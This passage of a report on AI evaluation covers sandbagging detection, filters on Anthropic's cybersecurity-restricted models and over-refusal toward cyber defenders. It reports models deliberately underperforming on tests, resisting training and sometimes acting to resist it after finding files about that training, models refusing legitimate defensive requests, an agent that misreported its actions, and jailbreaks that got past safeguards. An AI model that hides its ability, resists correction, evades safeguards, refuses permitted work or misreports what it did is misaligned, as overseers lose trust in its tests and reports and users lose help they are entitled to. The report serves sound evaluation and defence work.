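In the second phase, the blue team took a single transcript of a stronger model solving a task that was difficult for the model under test. The team repeatedly fine-tuned the tested model on that transcript and kept the version with the highest test score. This raised Cedar's score above its score with the password.

The team ran out of time to do the same for the hacking puzzles, so it didn't detect that Oak was underperforming. When the researchers later trained Oak on one demonstration, its score on the puzzles rose by about 35 points. The password had raised it by only 13, so the gain from training greatly overstated how much Oak had been underperforming.

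Training Cedar on one test usually improved its scores on others, because it sandbagged broadly. Training Oak on other tests barely improved its hacking score, so the demonstration had to come from the hacking test itself. Redwood Research calls this concentrated underperformance, and an evaluator who trains on related but easier or safer tasks could miss it.

Training the models to comply with harmful requests (helpful-only training) didn't raise any model's score and lowered most of them. Earlier studies had more success, but they often used training data much closer to the tests. So a model can keep sandbagging after helpful-only training, as Redwood Research warned.

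### Why removal is easier than detection

Honest models sometimes improved as well. Baobab gained 10 points on expert-level science questions, and the small reference model gained 10 points on reasoning problems. In noughts and crosses, most models rose to nearly 100% after seeing one game, because their opponent always played the same way and they could copy the winning moves.

An evaluator can think of the gain from training as a sum:

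gain = skill the model was hiding + ordinary improvement + luck

To detect sandbagging, the evaluator has to isolate the first term. The second is hard to estimate, since an honest model may also have done badly because it lacked a good prompt or wasn't familiar with the format. Keeping the best-scoring version of each model probably increases the third. An evaluator who only wants to remove sandbagging doesn't need to separate the terms, as long as the model ends up performing at its full ability.

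To conclude that a model can't do a task, evaluators need an upper limit on its score, but they don't need to explain why it originally failed. If the training taught the model something new, the limit is too high, which is the safer error when the task is dangerous.

The AI Security Institute's *Auditing games for sandbagging detection* argues that detection is still worth working on because sandbagging could be a sign that a model is deceptive in other ways. It would also cast doubt on every other test of the same model, including those for which nobody can write a correct demonstration.

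Evaluators can't always train sandbagging out of a model either. Outside testers often can't train the model, and open-ended work such as research has no perfect answer to copy. Taylor and colleagues add that demonstrations from one model may disrupt another's way of reasoning. They also warn that a model might perform well whenever it suspects it is being trained and keep sandbagging otherwise.

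### The five-point rule

Taylor and colleagues say they needed the five-point limit on the honest models' losses because they could not reliably verify that a model had lost a capability. They therefore had to assume that a model with a larger drop might have learned to underperform only under certain conditions.

The people who couldn't certify that a lower score reflected a real loss had trained the models themselves. They knew what data they had used and why, and they could compare each model with its original. An outside evaluator with less information will find it even harder to certify a loss.

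The rule also limited what the game could test. Fine-tuning had lowered Baobab's and Maple's scores on the hacking puzzles by about ten points, so the red team left those puzzles out for both models. A model that had lost a skill through successful unlearning couldn't have entered as an honest model, so the blue team never had to distinguish a removed skill from a hidden one, as an evaluator must after unlearning. The nearest case was Yew, which had only a small model's abilities, but the blue team was 95% sure that it was sandbagging.

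The game also had no borderline cases, because honest models had lost at most five points and sandbaggers were hiding at least ten. Evaluators can't count on such a gap outside a game.

### How far the game's results carry over

The two games used only one blue team and ten models in total, which is too few to estimate how often any of the methods would work. Both sandbaggers in the final game came from the same base model, Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, and all the tests had clear right answers. Some of the more promising results, such as the improvement in Oak, came after the researchers knew which models were sandbagging.

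A more basic limitation is that the red team trained the models to underperform. In a commentary on the game, Taylor and Bloom argue that this may have made the models unrealistically hard to detect. A model that sandbags for its own reasons would probably have to plan when and how to do it, and evaluators might find that planning in its written reasoning. Cedar and Oak did not need to plan this, and they may not even have represented themselves as sandbagging.

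The same training may have made the models unrealistically easy to correct. Cedar and Oak had only a trained habit, while a model with a goal to protect might adapt when evaluators try to bring out its skill. The success of a single demonstration is therefore weaker evidence about models that have a reason to resist. The failure of the transcripts is also weaker evidence about models that reason openly.

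### Whether a model can resist training

When nobody can write good demonstrations, evaluators may turn to reinforcement learning. In the version that Jang and colleagues used, the model gives several answers to each question, and the training compares them:

advantage = (score of the answer − average score of the group) / standard deviation of the group's scores

Reinforcement learning makes an answer more likely if it scores above the average of the model's attempts. If a model that is holding back fails every attempt equally, the training has nothing to reinforce. Its score then stays flat, as it would for a model that lacked the skill.

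Jang and colleagues trained models with 14 billion parameters to resist this process on selected tasks. On a test of writing code for graphics processors, a model that had been told, but not trained, to underperform recovered its normal score within 100 training steps. A model trained to underperform stayed well below that score for more than 500 steps.

Other models resisted only when the prompt contained a sign that they were in a safety test. On a set of biology questions, one such model improved in ordinary conditions but got worse in test conditions, although training rewarded correct answers in both. An evaluator who saw only the test conditions might have concluded that the model couldn't learn the subject.

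Fine-tuning on correct examples quickly undid the resistance. On the biology questions, ten training steps raised accuracy in test conditions from 80% to 98%. On programming, recovery took about 80 to 100 steps, using examples from a model with only 4 billion parameters. The researchers had kept only that model's good answers, which may be why such a small model was enough. They regard these results as a basic check, because correct examples may not exist for the tasks that worry evaluators most.

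The same study found that reinforcement learning was harder to resist on tasks that gave partial credit. Different answers to these tasks earn different scores, so the training has something to reinforce. Evaluators who rely on reinforcement learning can therefore score each step of a task separately.

Unlike in the auditing game, an automated monitor reliably distinguished Jang and colleagues' models from weaker honest ones, even when it saw only their final answers. These models had learned to reason explicitly about underperforming, which may have made them easier to catch than Cedar. All the models came from one family, and the researchers used only one reinforcement learning method, so other methods might have overcome the resistance.

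### Evidence from frontier models

Jang and colleagues also tested leading commercial models that nobody had trained to resist. When the researchers used the prompt to explain the training, encourage strategic thinking and supply a plan for underperforming, Gemini 3.0 Pro's accuracy fell by about 58 percentage points and Claude Sonnet 4.5's by about 45. Those figures mostly measure how readily the models followed the prompt. When the models were told only that they were in training, they rarely underperformed to influence it.

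The results were less reassuring when models found the information for themselves. The researchers gave twelve models a neutral prompt and left files about the training where the models could read them. Another AI model classified 17.9% of the responses (43 of 240) as deliberate attempts to resist training when the files contained the least information, and 23.3% (56 of 240) when they contained the most. With 20 trials per model in each case, this difference could be chance. Many more models reasoned about the training without acting on it.

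These findings make evaluation awareness (a model's recognition that it is being tested) important, since a model that sandbags for its own reasons probably needs it. In *Claude Opus 4.8*, the blogger thezvi reports Anthropic's finding that Claude Opus 4.8 mentioned being tested more often than recent models such as Opus 4.7 and Mythos did. An automated audit suggested the opposite, but Anthropic seemed confident that the audit was wrong. Counting such remarks misses any awareness that the model doesn't put into words.

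Developers' checks for sandbagging have the same weakness. Anthropic's (2026) system card for Claude Opus 4.6 covers dangerous capabilities, sabotage and evaluation awareness. According to thezvi's *Claude Opus 4.6*, the company had a model grade 1,000 randomly sampled transcripts from its dangerous-capability tests for sandbagging or refusals. Anthropic thought a model would be unlikely to sandbag without ever saying so in its reasoning. thezvi doubts that this assumption will continue to hold, and expects it to fail when the danger is greatest.

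Even if a grader found no sandbagging in 1,000 transcripts, the true rate could be as high as 0.3%, by the calculation for repeated failures. That limit would cover only sandbagging that the grader could recognise. The blue team read Cedar's transcripts far more carefully and found nothing suspicious.

In July 2026, Anthropic reported that its monitoring of Claude Opus 5 in internal use had found no sandbagging. The monitoring did find attempts to get around safety classifiers or network restrictions, in fewer than 0.01% of the responses it covered, so it could detect some rare misbehaviour. But ordinary work gives a model little reason to hide a dangerous skill, so this kind of monitoring could easily miss a model that sandbagged only in capability tests.

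## How is a system tested when a filter imposes the limit?

A filter leaves the model's skill intact, so evaluators can turn the filter off and measure what the model can do, as long as the model performs at its full ability. They then have to judge how much of that skill a user can still access with the filter on, and how hard it would be for the user to get more. One example is Anthropic's June 2026 release of Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5, which are the same model with different safeguards. The company published much of its reasoning about them.

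### One model, two configurations

Mythos 5 has its cybersecurity safeguards lifted and is available only to vetted partners, at first organisations that defend critical software. Fable 5 is available to everyone and has classifiers covering cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, attempts to copy Claude's abilities into other models, and the development of leading AI models. At launch, Anthropic also planned a version for selected biologists that would keep the cybersecurity classifiers but not the biology and chemistry ones.

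The cybersecurity filter works in two stages. A probe reads the model's activations in every conversation and passes anything suspicious to a separate language model. That model decides whether to block the conversation, taking the probe's result into account. It never receives what the probe lets through, so the filter can't catch more than the probe does. For example, if the probe caught 99% of harmful requests and the language model blocked 98% of those, the filter would stop about 97%.

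After a flag in Anthropic's own apps, Claude Opus 4.8, the company's next most capable public model at the time, answers instead of Fable 5, and the app tells the user. A test in the app therefore measures the combined work of two models. Programmers who connect their own software to Fable 5 get a refusal by default, although they can set up a fallback. Without a fallback, a test through this connection measures what Fable 5 does before the block.

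### The argument that Fable 5 adds nothing

According to Anthropic's June system card, Mythos 5 is much better than Opus 4.8 at attacking software, but Fable 5's classifiers consistently fire on the tests that show this, and Opus 4.8 then takes over. Anthropic therefore expects Fable 5 to perform almost identically to Opus 4.8 on cybersecurity tasks and give an attacker no additional help, so the card reports no cybersecurity capability scores for Fable 5.

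The two models differed most clearly in a test on the Firefox browser. Evaluators gave each model 50 groups of known crashes and five attempts at each group. An attempt fully succeeded if the model produced a working exploit, a program that used a weakness behind a crash to read a secret and copy it elsewhere. Mythos 5 fully succeeded in 221 of 250 attempts and Opus 4.8 in 22. The test left out some of the browser's defences, so these rates don't apply to attacks on a real browser.

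The best way to measure a filter is to run the same model on the same tasks with the filter off and then on. Anthropic did this in its system card for Opus 4.8, using that model's own safeguards. The table combines those results with Mythos 5's scores. In CyberGym, a model must reproduce known weaknesses from a description. The ExploitBench counts, from Anthropic's July card, are the number of runs that ended in complete control of the target program.

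| Test | Mythos 5, safeguards off | Opus 4.8, safeguards off | Opus 4.8, safeguards on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Firefox, working exploit | 88.4% | 8.8% | 0% |
| Firefox, at least partial progress | 90.0% | 68.8% | 0% |
| CyberGym, weakness reproduced | 83.8% | 78.8% | 1.0% |
| ExploitBench, complete exploits | 132 of 410 | 2 of 410 | mostly blocked |

Mythos 5 outperforms Opus 4.8 mostly at finishing an exploit. It is only slightly better at reproducing a known weakness, and Opus 4.8 makes at least partial progress in most Firefox attempts. The extra danger that Fable 5's filter has to block is therefore mostly in the later stages of an attack.

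The table also shows that "almost identical to Opus 4.8" is ambiguous. Opus 4.8 scored 8.8% with safeguards off, but the public normally uses it with safeguards on and would have got no exploits. If Fable 5 produced exploits in 8% of attempts, it would match the unrestricted Opus 4.8 but still give most people exploits they couldn't get before. The 8.8% is the right comparison only for security professionals whom Anthropic has exempted from the blocks.

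Even the unrestricted baseline is uncertain. In its June card, Anthropic reported that Opus 4.8 caused at least a crash in 61.5% of targets on OSS-Fuzz, a test of finding unknown weaknesses in open-source software. Its July card gives 38.5% for the same model on what looks like the same test. Mythos 5 scored 80.0%, so its advantage over Opus 4.8 is either about 18 points or more than 40, depending on which figure is used.

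### What happens before the flag

The evidence that the classifiers fire is strong. On ExploitBench, Fable 5's safeguards flagged 407 of 410 episodes, a miss rate of 0.7% with a 95% upper confidence limit of about 1.9%. That limit would be higher if attempts at the same weakness tended to have similar results, because the test covers only 41 weaknesses.

The user has the stronger model until the filter flags the conversation, and the flag doesn't undo the work already done. Anthropic reports that the flags came after 27 turns on average, out of a possible 300, though some episodes may have run much longer. If the fallback model then receives the conversation so far, as it normally would need to, it starts from the stronger model's work.

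The success rate of the whole system therefore has two parts:

success rate = (1 − f) × success when missed + f × success when flagged

Here f is the share of episodes that the filter flags, in this case 407/410. If flagged episodes succeed as often as Opus 4.8 does alone (2 times in 410, or 0.5%), the system succeeds only about 1.2% of the time, even in the worst case where all three missed episodes end in a complete exploit. The rate for Mythos 5 is 32%.

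The success rate of flagged episodes is uncertain. If the stronger model's early work raised it to a hypothetical 5%, Fable 5 could produce exploits more than ten times as often as Opus 4.8 alone. That would contradict Anthropic's conclusion even though the classifier flagged over 99% of the episodes.

Some evidence suggests that the head start is not large. For its launch post, Anthropic ran Fable 5 on cybersecurity tests in a mode that blocked flagged requests instead of passing them to Opus 4.8, and reported that Fable 5 made no progress, so the turns before the flag earned no credit by themselves. Opus 4.8 can also do much of the early work without help. It completes an average of five or six of the 16 stages on ExploitBench, so a head start that stopped there would save it time but might not get it any further.

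The blocking test supports a verdict about users who get refusals, because it measures the system they use. For people using the apps, the verdict still depends on the assumption that Opus 4.8 gains nothing from taking over partway through. Evaluators could check this by running the full system, including the fallback, on the same 410 episodes and comparing its results with those of Opus 4.8 starting from scratch. The assumption is plausible, but it would be better to test it directly, especially since the test already exists.

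Nobody tried to get past the safeguards in the blocking test either. The result therefore applies to a user who asks openly for help with an attack, something a determined attacker wouldn't do.

### Tasks that weaker models can do

Evaluators test how well a filter resists evasion by asking testers to use jailbreaks, techniques for getting a system to do what its safeguards should block. A failed jailbreak is hard to interpret if the task is too difficult for the model. The tester may have got past the filter, but the model then wrote an exploit that doesn't work, in which case evaluators would wrongly attribute the failure to the filter.

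Anthropic designed its tasks so that models as capable as Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7 could usually complete them. The tasks included exploiting weaknesses, writing malicious software and breaking into a target system. Fable 5 is more capable than either model, so when a tester couldn't get it to do a task, the safeguards were probably the reason.

Evaluators of the coding assistant could do the same. If the assistant writes a working network-listing program in 18 of 20 attempts with its classifier off and in none with it on, the classifier almost certainly caused the failures. If the assistant fails all 20 attempts with the classifier off, evaluators would learn nothing about the classifier by turning it on. They would have to pick an easier program that the same classifier ought to block.

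The drawback of easy tasks is that they are often less harmful, and ordinary administrators may have good reasons to do them. Anthropic says the tasks in one of its main tests are mostly simple and unrepresentative of real use, and that some require only encrypting files on a remote server. A filter might treat a long attack on a well-defended network differently. A long task gives the filter more chances to flag something, but the model also does more work before the attack as a whole becomes recognisable.

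Adding harder tasks that Mythos 5 usually completes and Opus 4.8 usually fails, such as the Firefox exploits, would help because they require the ability the filter is meant to withhold. Mythos 5 completes most of these tasks when it has no safeguards, so a failure on Fable 5 would still suggest that the filter was the cause. But testers would have to attack Fable 5 itself, because Opus 4.8 with the same filter would often fail for lack of skill.

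### The automated tester

In one test, Anthropic had a helpful-only version of Opus 4.7 try to get other models to complete short cybersecurity tasks. It had up to 400 turns with the target model, and it could go back to an earlier point or start again after a block.

With each model's usual safeguards in place, this automated tester succeeded on 73% of the tasks with Opus 4.7 as the target, 57% with Opus 4.8 and 5% with Fable 5. The success rate fell as the models became more capable, so a lack of skill can't explain the decline. The tester also completed most of the tasks with Opus 4.6, which has no blocking safeguards for cybersecurity, so the tasks were feasible. Anthropic doesn't consider the 5% success rate with Fable 5 a significant weakness, because some of the tasks were simple and had legitimate uses.

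The 5% depends on who is attacking. Anthropic trained Fable 5's classifiers partly on attacks from its own automated testers and developed this tester as part of the same work. If the training attacks resembled the test attacks, the filter would do better in this test than against an attacker who used different methods. The June card also doesn't give the number of tasks, so readers can't calculate a margin of error.

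By September, Anthropic had revised the test. It removed two tasks, added seven, improved the checks for cheating and ran the test eight times for each model. Fable 5 and its successor, Fable 5.1, were about equally resistant. Repeated runs make the comparison between models more reliable, but they don't show how well the filter would resist a different kind of attacker.

### Attacks by people

Anthropic distinguishes task-specific jailbreaks, which unlock one task, from universal ones, which unlock most or all of them. Universal jailbreaks are more dangerous because an attacker doesn't have to find a new one for each step. Before the release, several outside groups, including AISI and the testing companies Trajectory Labs, 10a Labs and ALICE, looked for both kinds. There was also a bug bounty competition, with public and private parts, that paid people for finding flaws.

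| Testers | What they attacked | Effort | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public bounty | Opus 4.8 with similar safeguards | About 100,000 attempts | Two task-specific jailbreaks |
| Private bounty | Fable 5 | 2,000 submissions | None |
| AISI | Fable 5's final launch safeguards | A few hours, then about two days | Answers to single questions, then some multi-step attacks |
| Trajectory Labs | Mainly Opus 4.8 with similar safeguards | At least ten days | One Firefox task and several simpler ones |
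| 10a Labs | Mainly Opus 4.8 with similar safeguards | About 20 hours | None |
| ALICE | Opus 4.8 with similar safeguards | Not stated | No task completed |

None of them had found a universal jailbreak by the time of the release. But the 100,000 attempts in the public bounty are weaker evidence than they sound. Anthropic estimates that they took about 1,000 hours in total, or one every 36 seconds, so many were probably small variations on the attempt before. Kaur counts a person's whole campaign of adapted prompts as one trial. If a serious campaign takes 20 hours, 1,000 hours is only 50 trials. Even if all 50 fail to find a universal jailbreak, the chance that the next campaign will find one could still be almost 6%. Treating the attempts as 100,000 independent trials would put that upper limit at 0.003%.

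Anthropic lists other limits of the bounty. Participants couldn't connect their own software to the model, so they couldn't automate their attacks extensively. They also couldn't return to an earlier point in a conversation after a block, as the automated tester could. The private bounty was short, and strict checks on participants kept the number of attempts low.

The public bounty also tested Opus 4.8 rather than Fable 5, with the same second-stage classifier and a probe that Anthropic had trained on the same data. But a probe reads the activations of one model, so a probe for Opus 4.8 may miss different things from a probe for Fable 5. Safeguards of the same level can evidently let more through on one model than on another. In Anthropic's earlier paired tests on CyberGym, they cut Opus 4.8's score from 78.8% to 1.0% but Opus 4.7's only from 73.1% to 7.1%.

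AISI's results are the most informative because it had professionals attack the final version of the safeguards. Within a few hours, they found a jailbreak that got the model to answer single questions about subjects such as exploiting weaknesses. After roughly two more days, they could sometimes get the model through several steps of an attack using tools. They couldn't reliably get it to complete long attacks, and were still working on this when Fable 5 came out. AISI called the results interim and warned that the time taken shouldn't be used to compare Fable 5 with other models, because AISI had to adapt its methods to a new kind of test.

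Fable 5 refused every harmful single request that another outside partner tried, with or without any of 30 publicly known jailbreaks. That result guarantees little, since AISI quickly succeeded with single questions. Testing known techniques only shows whether the filter stops those techniques, which the developer can prepare for. It is much weaker evidence that the filter would stop an expert who invents a new one.

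Trajectory Labs' tests also showed that the safeguards slowed skilled people down considerably but didn't stop them completely. The group found a way to exploit a Firefox weakness on an earlier version of the safeguards, then needed five days to make it work on the launch version. It spent about five more days on a different approach and still found no universal jailbreak.

Anthropic claims only that it expected the classifiers to withstand several days of continuous attack by leading experts, and it hopes that any remaining jailbreaks will be slow and expensive enough for it to detect them before they are widely used. A verdict that a filtered system can't do a task should therefore state how much effort the filter has withstood. The June evidence supports such a verdict for a member of the public who asks openly or tries well-known tricks, but not for a skilled team with a week to spare,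 because AISI made partial progress in less time.

### What a bypass gives the attacker

After the release, researchers at Amazon reported that they had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards. The model had identified several software weaknesses and written code showing how to exploit one of them. The report led to a US government order, and Anthropic suspended both models for more than two weeks. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes how the company assessed the bypass.

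Anthropic gave the same work to less capable models. Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7 all found the same weaknesses. All eight models tested on the demonstration, including Anthropic's small Claude Haiku 4.5, could reproduce it. Anthropic concluded that the bypass had exposed nothing unique to Mythos-level models and had only involved routine defensive work.

This comparison is a sensible way to judge what the researchers obtained, because a bypass gives an attacker little if a weaker public model can do the same thing. The comparison is fair only if the weaker models received no more guidance than Fable 5 did. A weakness is easier to find if the instructions name the file it is in, and the post doesn't describe the instructions. The result also covers only what the researchers asked for. A technique that produced harmless work once might produce something worse with a harder request,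 so evaluators should try it on tasks that only the stronger model can do.

Anthropic sets the filter to block many requests that are probably harmless, which creates a safety margin around the dangerous ones but causes more false alarms. A jailbreak may therefore get past the filter but only unlock requests within that margin, without reaching anything dangerous. Anthropic believes this was true of every Fable 5 jailbreak reported by the end of June.

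The company proposes to score jailbreaks on how far they take a user beyond existing tools, how many different tasks they unlock, how little work it takes to turn them into an attack, and how easily others could find them. These scores are more useful to an evaluator than a count of successful jailbreaks, because two jailbreaks that each unlock a simple task are less worrying than one that unlocks everything Mythos 5 can do.

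Anthropic then trained a new classifier that blocks the reported technique more than 99% of the time. Researchers at the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested the old and new safeguards and, according to Anthropic, agreed that both were extremely strong. Anthropic already knew about the technique when it trained the classifier, so the 99% figure doesn't measure how well the filter would block a new one.

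### The same argument in September

Anthropic released Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 on 1 September 2026, again as one model in two configurations. It repeated its earlier argument almost word for word, saying that Fable 5.1 adds nothing on cybersecurity tasks because the classifiers consistently fire on the cybersecurity tests and flagged requests go to Opus 4.8. Anthropic again left out separate capability scores.

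The argument now depends more on the filter. Mythos 5.1 produced working exploits in 245 of 250 Firefox attempts (98.0%), while the fallback model was still Opus 4.8, whose rate was 8.8%. A bypass that gave full access to the underlying model would help an attacker more than it would have in June.

Anthropic had also loosened the filter to let Fable 5.1 look for weaknesses in source code, because this mostly helps people who are defending their own software. For this task, users get Fable 5.1, the stronger model, rather than Opus 4.8. The claim that Fable 5.1 adds nothing "on cyber tasks" is therefore too broad. It could be true of writing exploits, which the filter still blocks, but finding weaknesses in source code is also a cybersecurity task, and a separate test would be needed to show that Fable 5.1 is no better at it than Opus 4.8.

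Outside testers attacked Fable 5.1 directly. Trajectory Labs spent about 74 hours and sent more than 6,500 requests, and 10a Labs ran over 6,700 prompts without getting anything that could serve as a weapon. The security company Gray Swan used an automated attacker on 100 harmful questions and 100 ambiguous ones, whose answers could have harmful or harmless uses. It got useful information on two of the ambiguous questions and none of the harmful ones. By the rule of three, this attacker's success rate on similar harmful questions could still be as high as 3%.

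Trajectory Labs reported 11 possible bypasses. Anthropic reviewed them and found that one involved only permitted work and six others hadn't led to a working exploit. The remaining four had led to working exploits, but in each case a less capable model had supplied the critical steps. Anthropic expects that such models could do as well without Fable 5.1's help.

Evaluators could test that expectation in the same way as the filter, by giving the weaker model the same four tasks, with the same people and amount of time, but without access to Fable 5.1. If it succeeded as often, Fable 5.1 would have added nothing. If it took much longer or failed, Fable 5.1 would have helped the attackers even though the filter had stopped it from writing a complete exploit.

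## When does a restriction make a system unfit for its job?

A filter that stops an attacker from getting an exploit can also stop a network administrator from getting a fix. An organisation that relies on a restricted system therefore needs an evaluator to judge whether the system still does its job well enough. The evaluator has to write down what that job is before running any tests.

### The role as a list of tasks

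An evaluator can describe a role as a list of tasks, each with a minimum standard (the lowest success rate the organisation will accept) and a weight (the task's share of the work). The evaluator also marks any task where failure is enough on its own to disqualify the system.

Suppose the company adds a filter against hacking to its coding assistant. The numbers in this table are invented.

| Task | Weight | Minimum | Disqualifies alone? | Before filter | After filter |
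|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Writing small programs | 40% | 80% | No | 92% | 93% |
| Fixing bugs | 30% | 75% | No | 88% | 88% |
| Writing documentation | 20% | 80% | No | 95% | 96% |
| Finding computers with out-of-date software | 10% | 90% | Yes | 94% | 40% |

The assistant now fails more than half the time at the one task where failure disqualifies it, so the company will have vulnerable computers that it doesn't know about. A manager who saw only the weighted average (the sum of each score multiplied by its weight) might well keep the assistant, because the average falls only from 91.6% to 86.8%.

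A task can lower the average score by no more than its own weight. If a task makes up 5% of the work, a system can go from perfect to useless at it and the average will drop by only 5 points. Restrictions often cause this kind of concentrated loss because they target only particular subjects.

The evaluator shouldn't use the weights to decide how often to test each task, either. In a test of 400 tasks chosen by weight, only 40 would involve finding out-of-date software. Even if the assistant succeeded at 39 of them, the lower 95% limit on its success rate would be just under 89%, which is too low to show that it meets the 90% minimum. To show that with one failure, the evaluator needs at least 46 attempts.

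Anthropic brought Fable 5 back in July with an extra classifier. Mercor's *Fable 5 is back* reports that the model's score on APEX-SWE, a test of software engineering, then slipped from 61.3% to 59.3% on integration tasks and fell from 69.7% to 50.3% on tasks that involve diagnosing faults from a running system's data. A team that mostly diagnoses faults would have had good reason to reconsider using Fable 5, but would have missed it by looking only at the overall ranking, where the model still came first, 9.5 points ahead of Claude Opus 4.8.

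### The non-inferiority test

Some loss is usually acceptable, and the organisation has to decide how much. A non-inferiority test asks whether the loss is smaller than a margin that the evaluator fixed before seeing the results. The starting hypothesis is that the loss is at least as large as the margin, and the evaluator rejects it only if the upper limit on the loss falls below the margin:

upper limit = (old − new) + 1.645 × √(old × (1 − old)/n + new × (1 − new)/n)

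Here "old" and "new" are the success rates before and after the restriction, n is the number of tasks given to each version, and 1.645 is the value for 95% confidence. Suppose the old version succeeds at 90% of its tasks and the new one at 87%, and the margin is 5 percentage points.

| Tasks per version | Measured loss | Lower limit | Upper limit | Is the loss under 5 points? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
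| 400 | 3 points | −0.7 | 6.7 | Not shown |
| 2,000 | 3 points | 1.3 | 4.7 | Yes |

With 400 tasks each, the difference could be due to chance, since the lower limit is below zero. But the loss could also be as large as 6.7 points, so the new version doesn't pass. With 2,000 tasks each, the new version is measurably worse than the old one but still passes, because the loss is almost certainly smaller than the organisation said it could tolerate.

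Published comparisons can also be too small. Mercor found that Fable 5 scored 43.6% on APEX-Agents, a test of longer professional tasks, before the suspension and 43.3% afterwards, and called the scores statistically flat. If each version had made one independent attempt at each of the 480 tasks, the upper limit on the loss would be about 5.6 points, which would exceed a 5-point margin. The real limit is probably lower, because both versions faced the same tasks.

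Testing both versions on the same tasks greatly reduces the uncertainty, because only the tasks on which the versions differ contribute to it. In the 400-task example, suppose the filter makes the new version fail 16 tasks that the old version could do, and the new version happens to succeed at 4 that the old one failed. The loss is still 3 points, but the upper limit falls from 6.7 to 4.8, so the new version passes.

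The margin should depend on the consequences of failure. If the assistant does 1,000 tasks a month, a 5-point drop means 50 more failures that somebody has to deal with. The margin should also be chosen before the test, because an evaluator who already had the first row of the table could pick 7 points to fit the result. A stricter margin requires more testing. If the true loss is 3 points, an evaluator who wants an 80% chance of a pass needs about 3,100 separate tasks per version with a 5-point margin, and about four times as many with a 4-point margin.

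Passing a non-inferiority test doesn't establish fitness, because a system that was already below the minimum standard can lose almost nothing and still be unfit. A system that was far above the standard can also lose 10 points and remain good enough. The test is most useful when the organisation was satisfied with the old version and has no better standard than that version's performance. Even then, the evaluator should apply it to each disqualifying task separately, because an average can hide a large loss on one task.

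### Refusals in a cyber-defence competition

The most obvious way a restriction can damage a system's work is over-refusal, or declining legitimate requests. In *Defensive Refusal Bias*, Campbell, Kale and colleagues (2026) measured over-refusal at the AI data and testing company Scale AI. They used 2,390 real exchanges from the National Collegiate Cyber Defense Competition, in which student teams defend live computer systems against professional attackers. Every request came from a defender, and the models were Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4o and Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct.

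The models refused 291 of the requests, or 12.2%. Claude 3.5 Sonnet refused 19.5%, GPT-4o 10.2% and Llama 6.6%. Refusal rates varied more by task. The models refused 43.8% of requests about system hardening (tightening a computer's settings against attack), 34.3% of those about analysing malicious software and none about log analysis. The same refusal behaviour could therefore make a model unfit for a team that hardens systems without affecting one that only analyses logs.

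Requests containing words such as "exploit" or "payload" were refused 30.5% of the time, compared with 11.2% for the rest. Requests that said the work was authorised were also refused more often (21.8%) than those that didn't (11.6%). Rewriting those requests to remove the claim lowered their refusal rate to 13.7%. Campbell and colleagues suggest that models may have learned to associate claims of authorisation with jailbreaks.

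These figures are probably too high. The researchers detected refusals by searching for stock phrases, and when they checked 200 responses by hand, they judged 35% to be refusals, while the software had counted 50%. The stock phrases include "potentially malicious" and "could be used for", which a helpful answer about malicious software might also contain. The overcounting could therefore be worst in the tasks with the highest reported rates.

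The zero for log analysis should also be read with caution because of how the requests were sorted. Software categorized them by keyword, and a request that matched several categories went into whichever came first on a fixed list, where log analysis was last. A request to search the logs for signs of malware would have counted as malware analysis, so the log category was left with the requests least likely to look dangerous.

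Campbell (2026), in *AI Safety as Denial-of-Service for Defenders*, describes the 12.2% as outright refusals and adds that the rate would be higher if it included unhelpfully vague answers. According to the study that reported the figure, it already includes them, along with deflections such as advice to consult a professional. The study covers only single requests by students to models from 2024. A defender can often reword a refused request and try again, so a refusal doesn't always mean the task has failed.

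A refusal may be more serious when an AI agent is working alone. Campbell and colleagues worry that an agent responding to a break-in could fail at one step, leave the computer exposed and still report that it had finished. They didn't test this, but Khurdi found that one family of models misreported its actions.

### The case for accepting the loss

Some of these refusals are hard to call mistakes. In one of the study's examples, a student asked Llama for a program that would try default passwords on every web application on a network, to train for a competition. Llama refused, then gave an outline when the researchers reworded the request. The student was entitled to help, but an intruder could use the same program and also claim to be in a competition, so a model that accepted every such claim would offer no protection.

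Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) argues for accepting much broader losses. The company launched Fable 5 with almost all biology questions blocked, knowing this would frustrate people with legitimate questions. It judged that misuse could be catastrophic, and that waiting for a more precise filter would have delayed the model for everybody by weeks or months. It also points out that beneficial and harmful work can look alike in biology. For example, scientists who make live vaccines must grow the pathogen they want to protect against.

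The argument depends on the restriction keeping something from attackers. Bianco (2026), in *The safety penalty*, objects that attackers can choose models with fewer restrictions, so refusals hinder defenders but not attackers. Bianco writes for Cisco Talos, which sells security services, and argues that freely downloadable models have closed most of the gap in reasoning. The objection is strong when those models can do the blocked task, such as explaining known malware, but much weaker when only the restricted model does it well, as Anthropic reported of Mythos 5's exploits.

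Even if the loss is worth accepting for society, it can make a system unfit for a particular job. For example, a hospital laboratory may agree with what Anthropic says about biology but still need a model that answers its questions.

### How to score a fallback

A fallback gives the user an answer from a weaker model, and evaluators have disagreed about whether that counts as a success. *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, describes how several evaluators scored Fable 5. Some included the weaker model's answers in the system's score. Others counted them as failures or reported separate results for the tasks that Fable 5 did alone.

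The testing company Vals AI reports in *Claude Fable 5* that it ran the model with Opus 4.8 as its fallback because the model refused often, especially on biology and cybersecurity. It later tested Fable 5.1 with two fallbacks, Opus 5 and Opus 4.8. Vals AI's *Claude Fable 5.1* (2026) and the DeepLearning.AI article give scores under both rules.

| Model and test | Fallback answers count | Fallbacks count as failures |
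|---|---|---|
| Fable 5, Vals Index | 75.14% | 74.92% |
| Fable 5, GPQA Diamond (science questions) | 93.18% | 55.56% |
| Fable 5.1, Vals Index | 67.87% | 66.85% |
| Fable 5.1, Terminal-Bench 2.1 | 85.02% | 79.03% |
| Fable 5.1, SRE Bench | 22.90% | 10.69% |

The rule barely affects the Vals Index, which combines several tests, but it moves Fable 5 from second place to 94th on GPQA Diamond.

Fable 5.1 did 67 of the 262 SRE Bench tasks alone and had help from a fallback model on the other 195. The two percentages imply 60 successes in total, 28 of them on the tasks it did alone. That is a success rate of 42% without help and 16% with it, a difference that a single score would leave out. The fallback models are weaker, which may explain the gap, but the filter may also have flagged harder tasks. To find out, Vals AI would have to give the same 195 tasks to a version without the filter.

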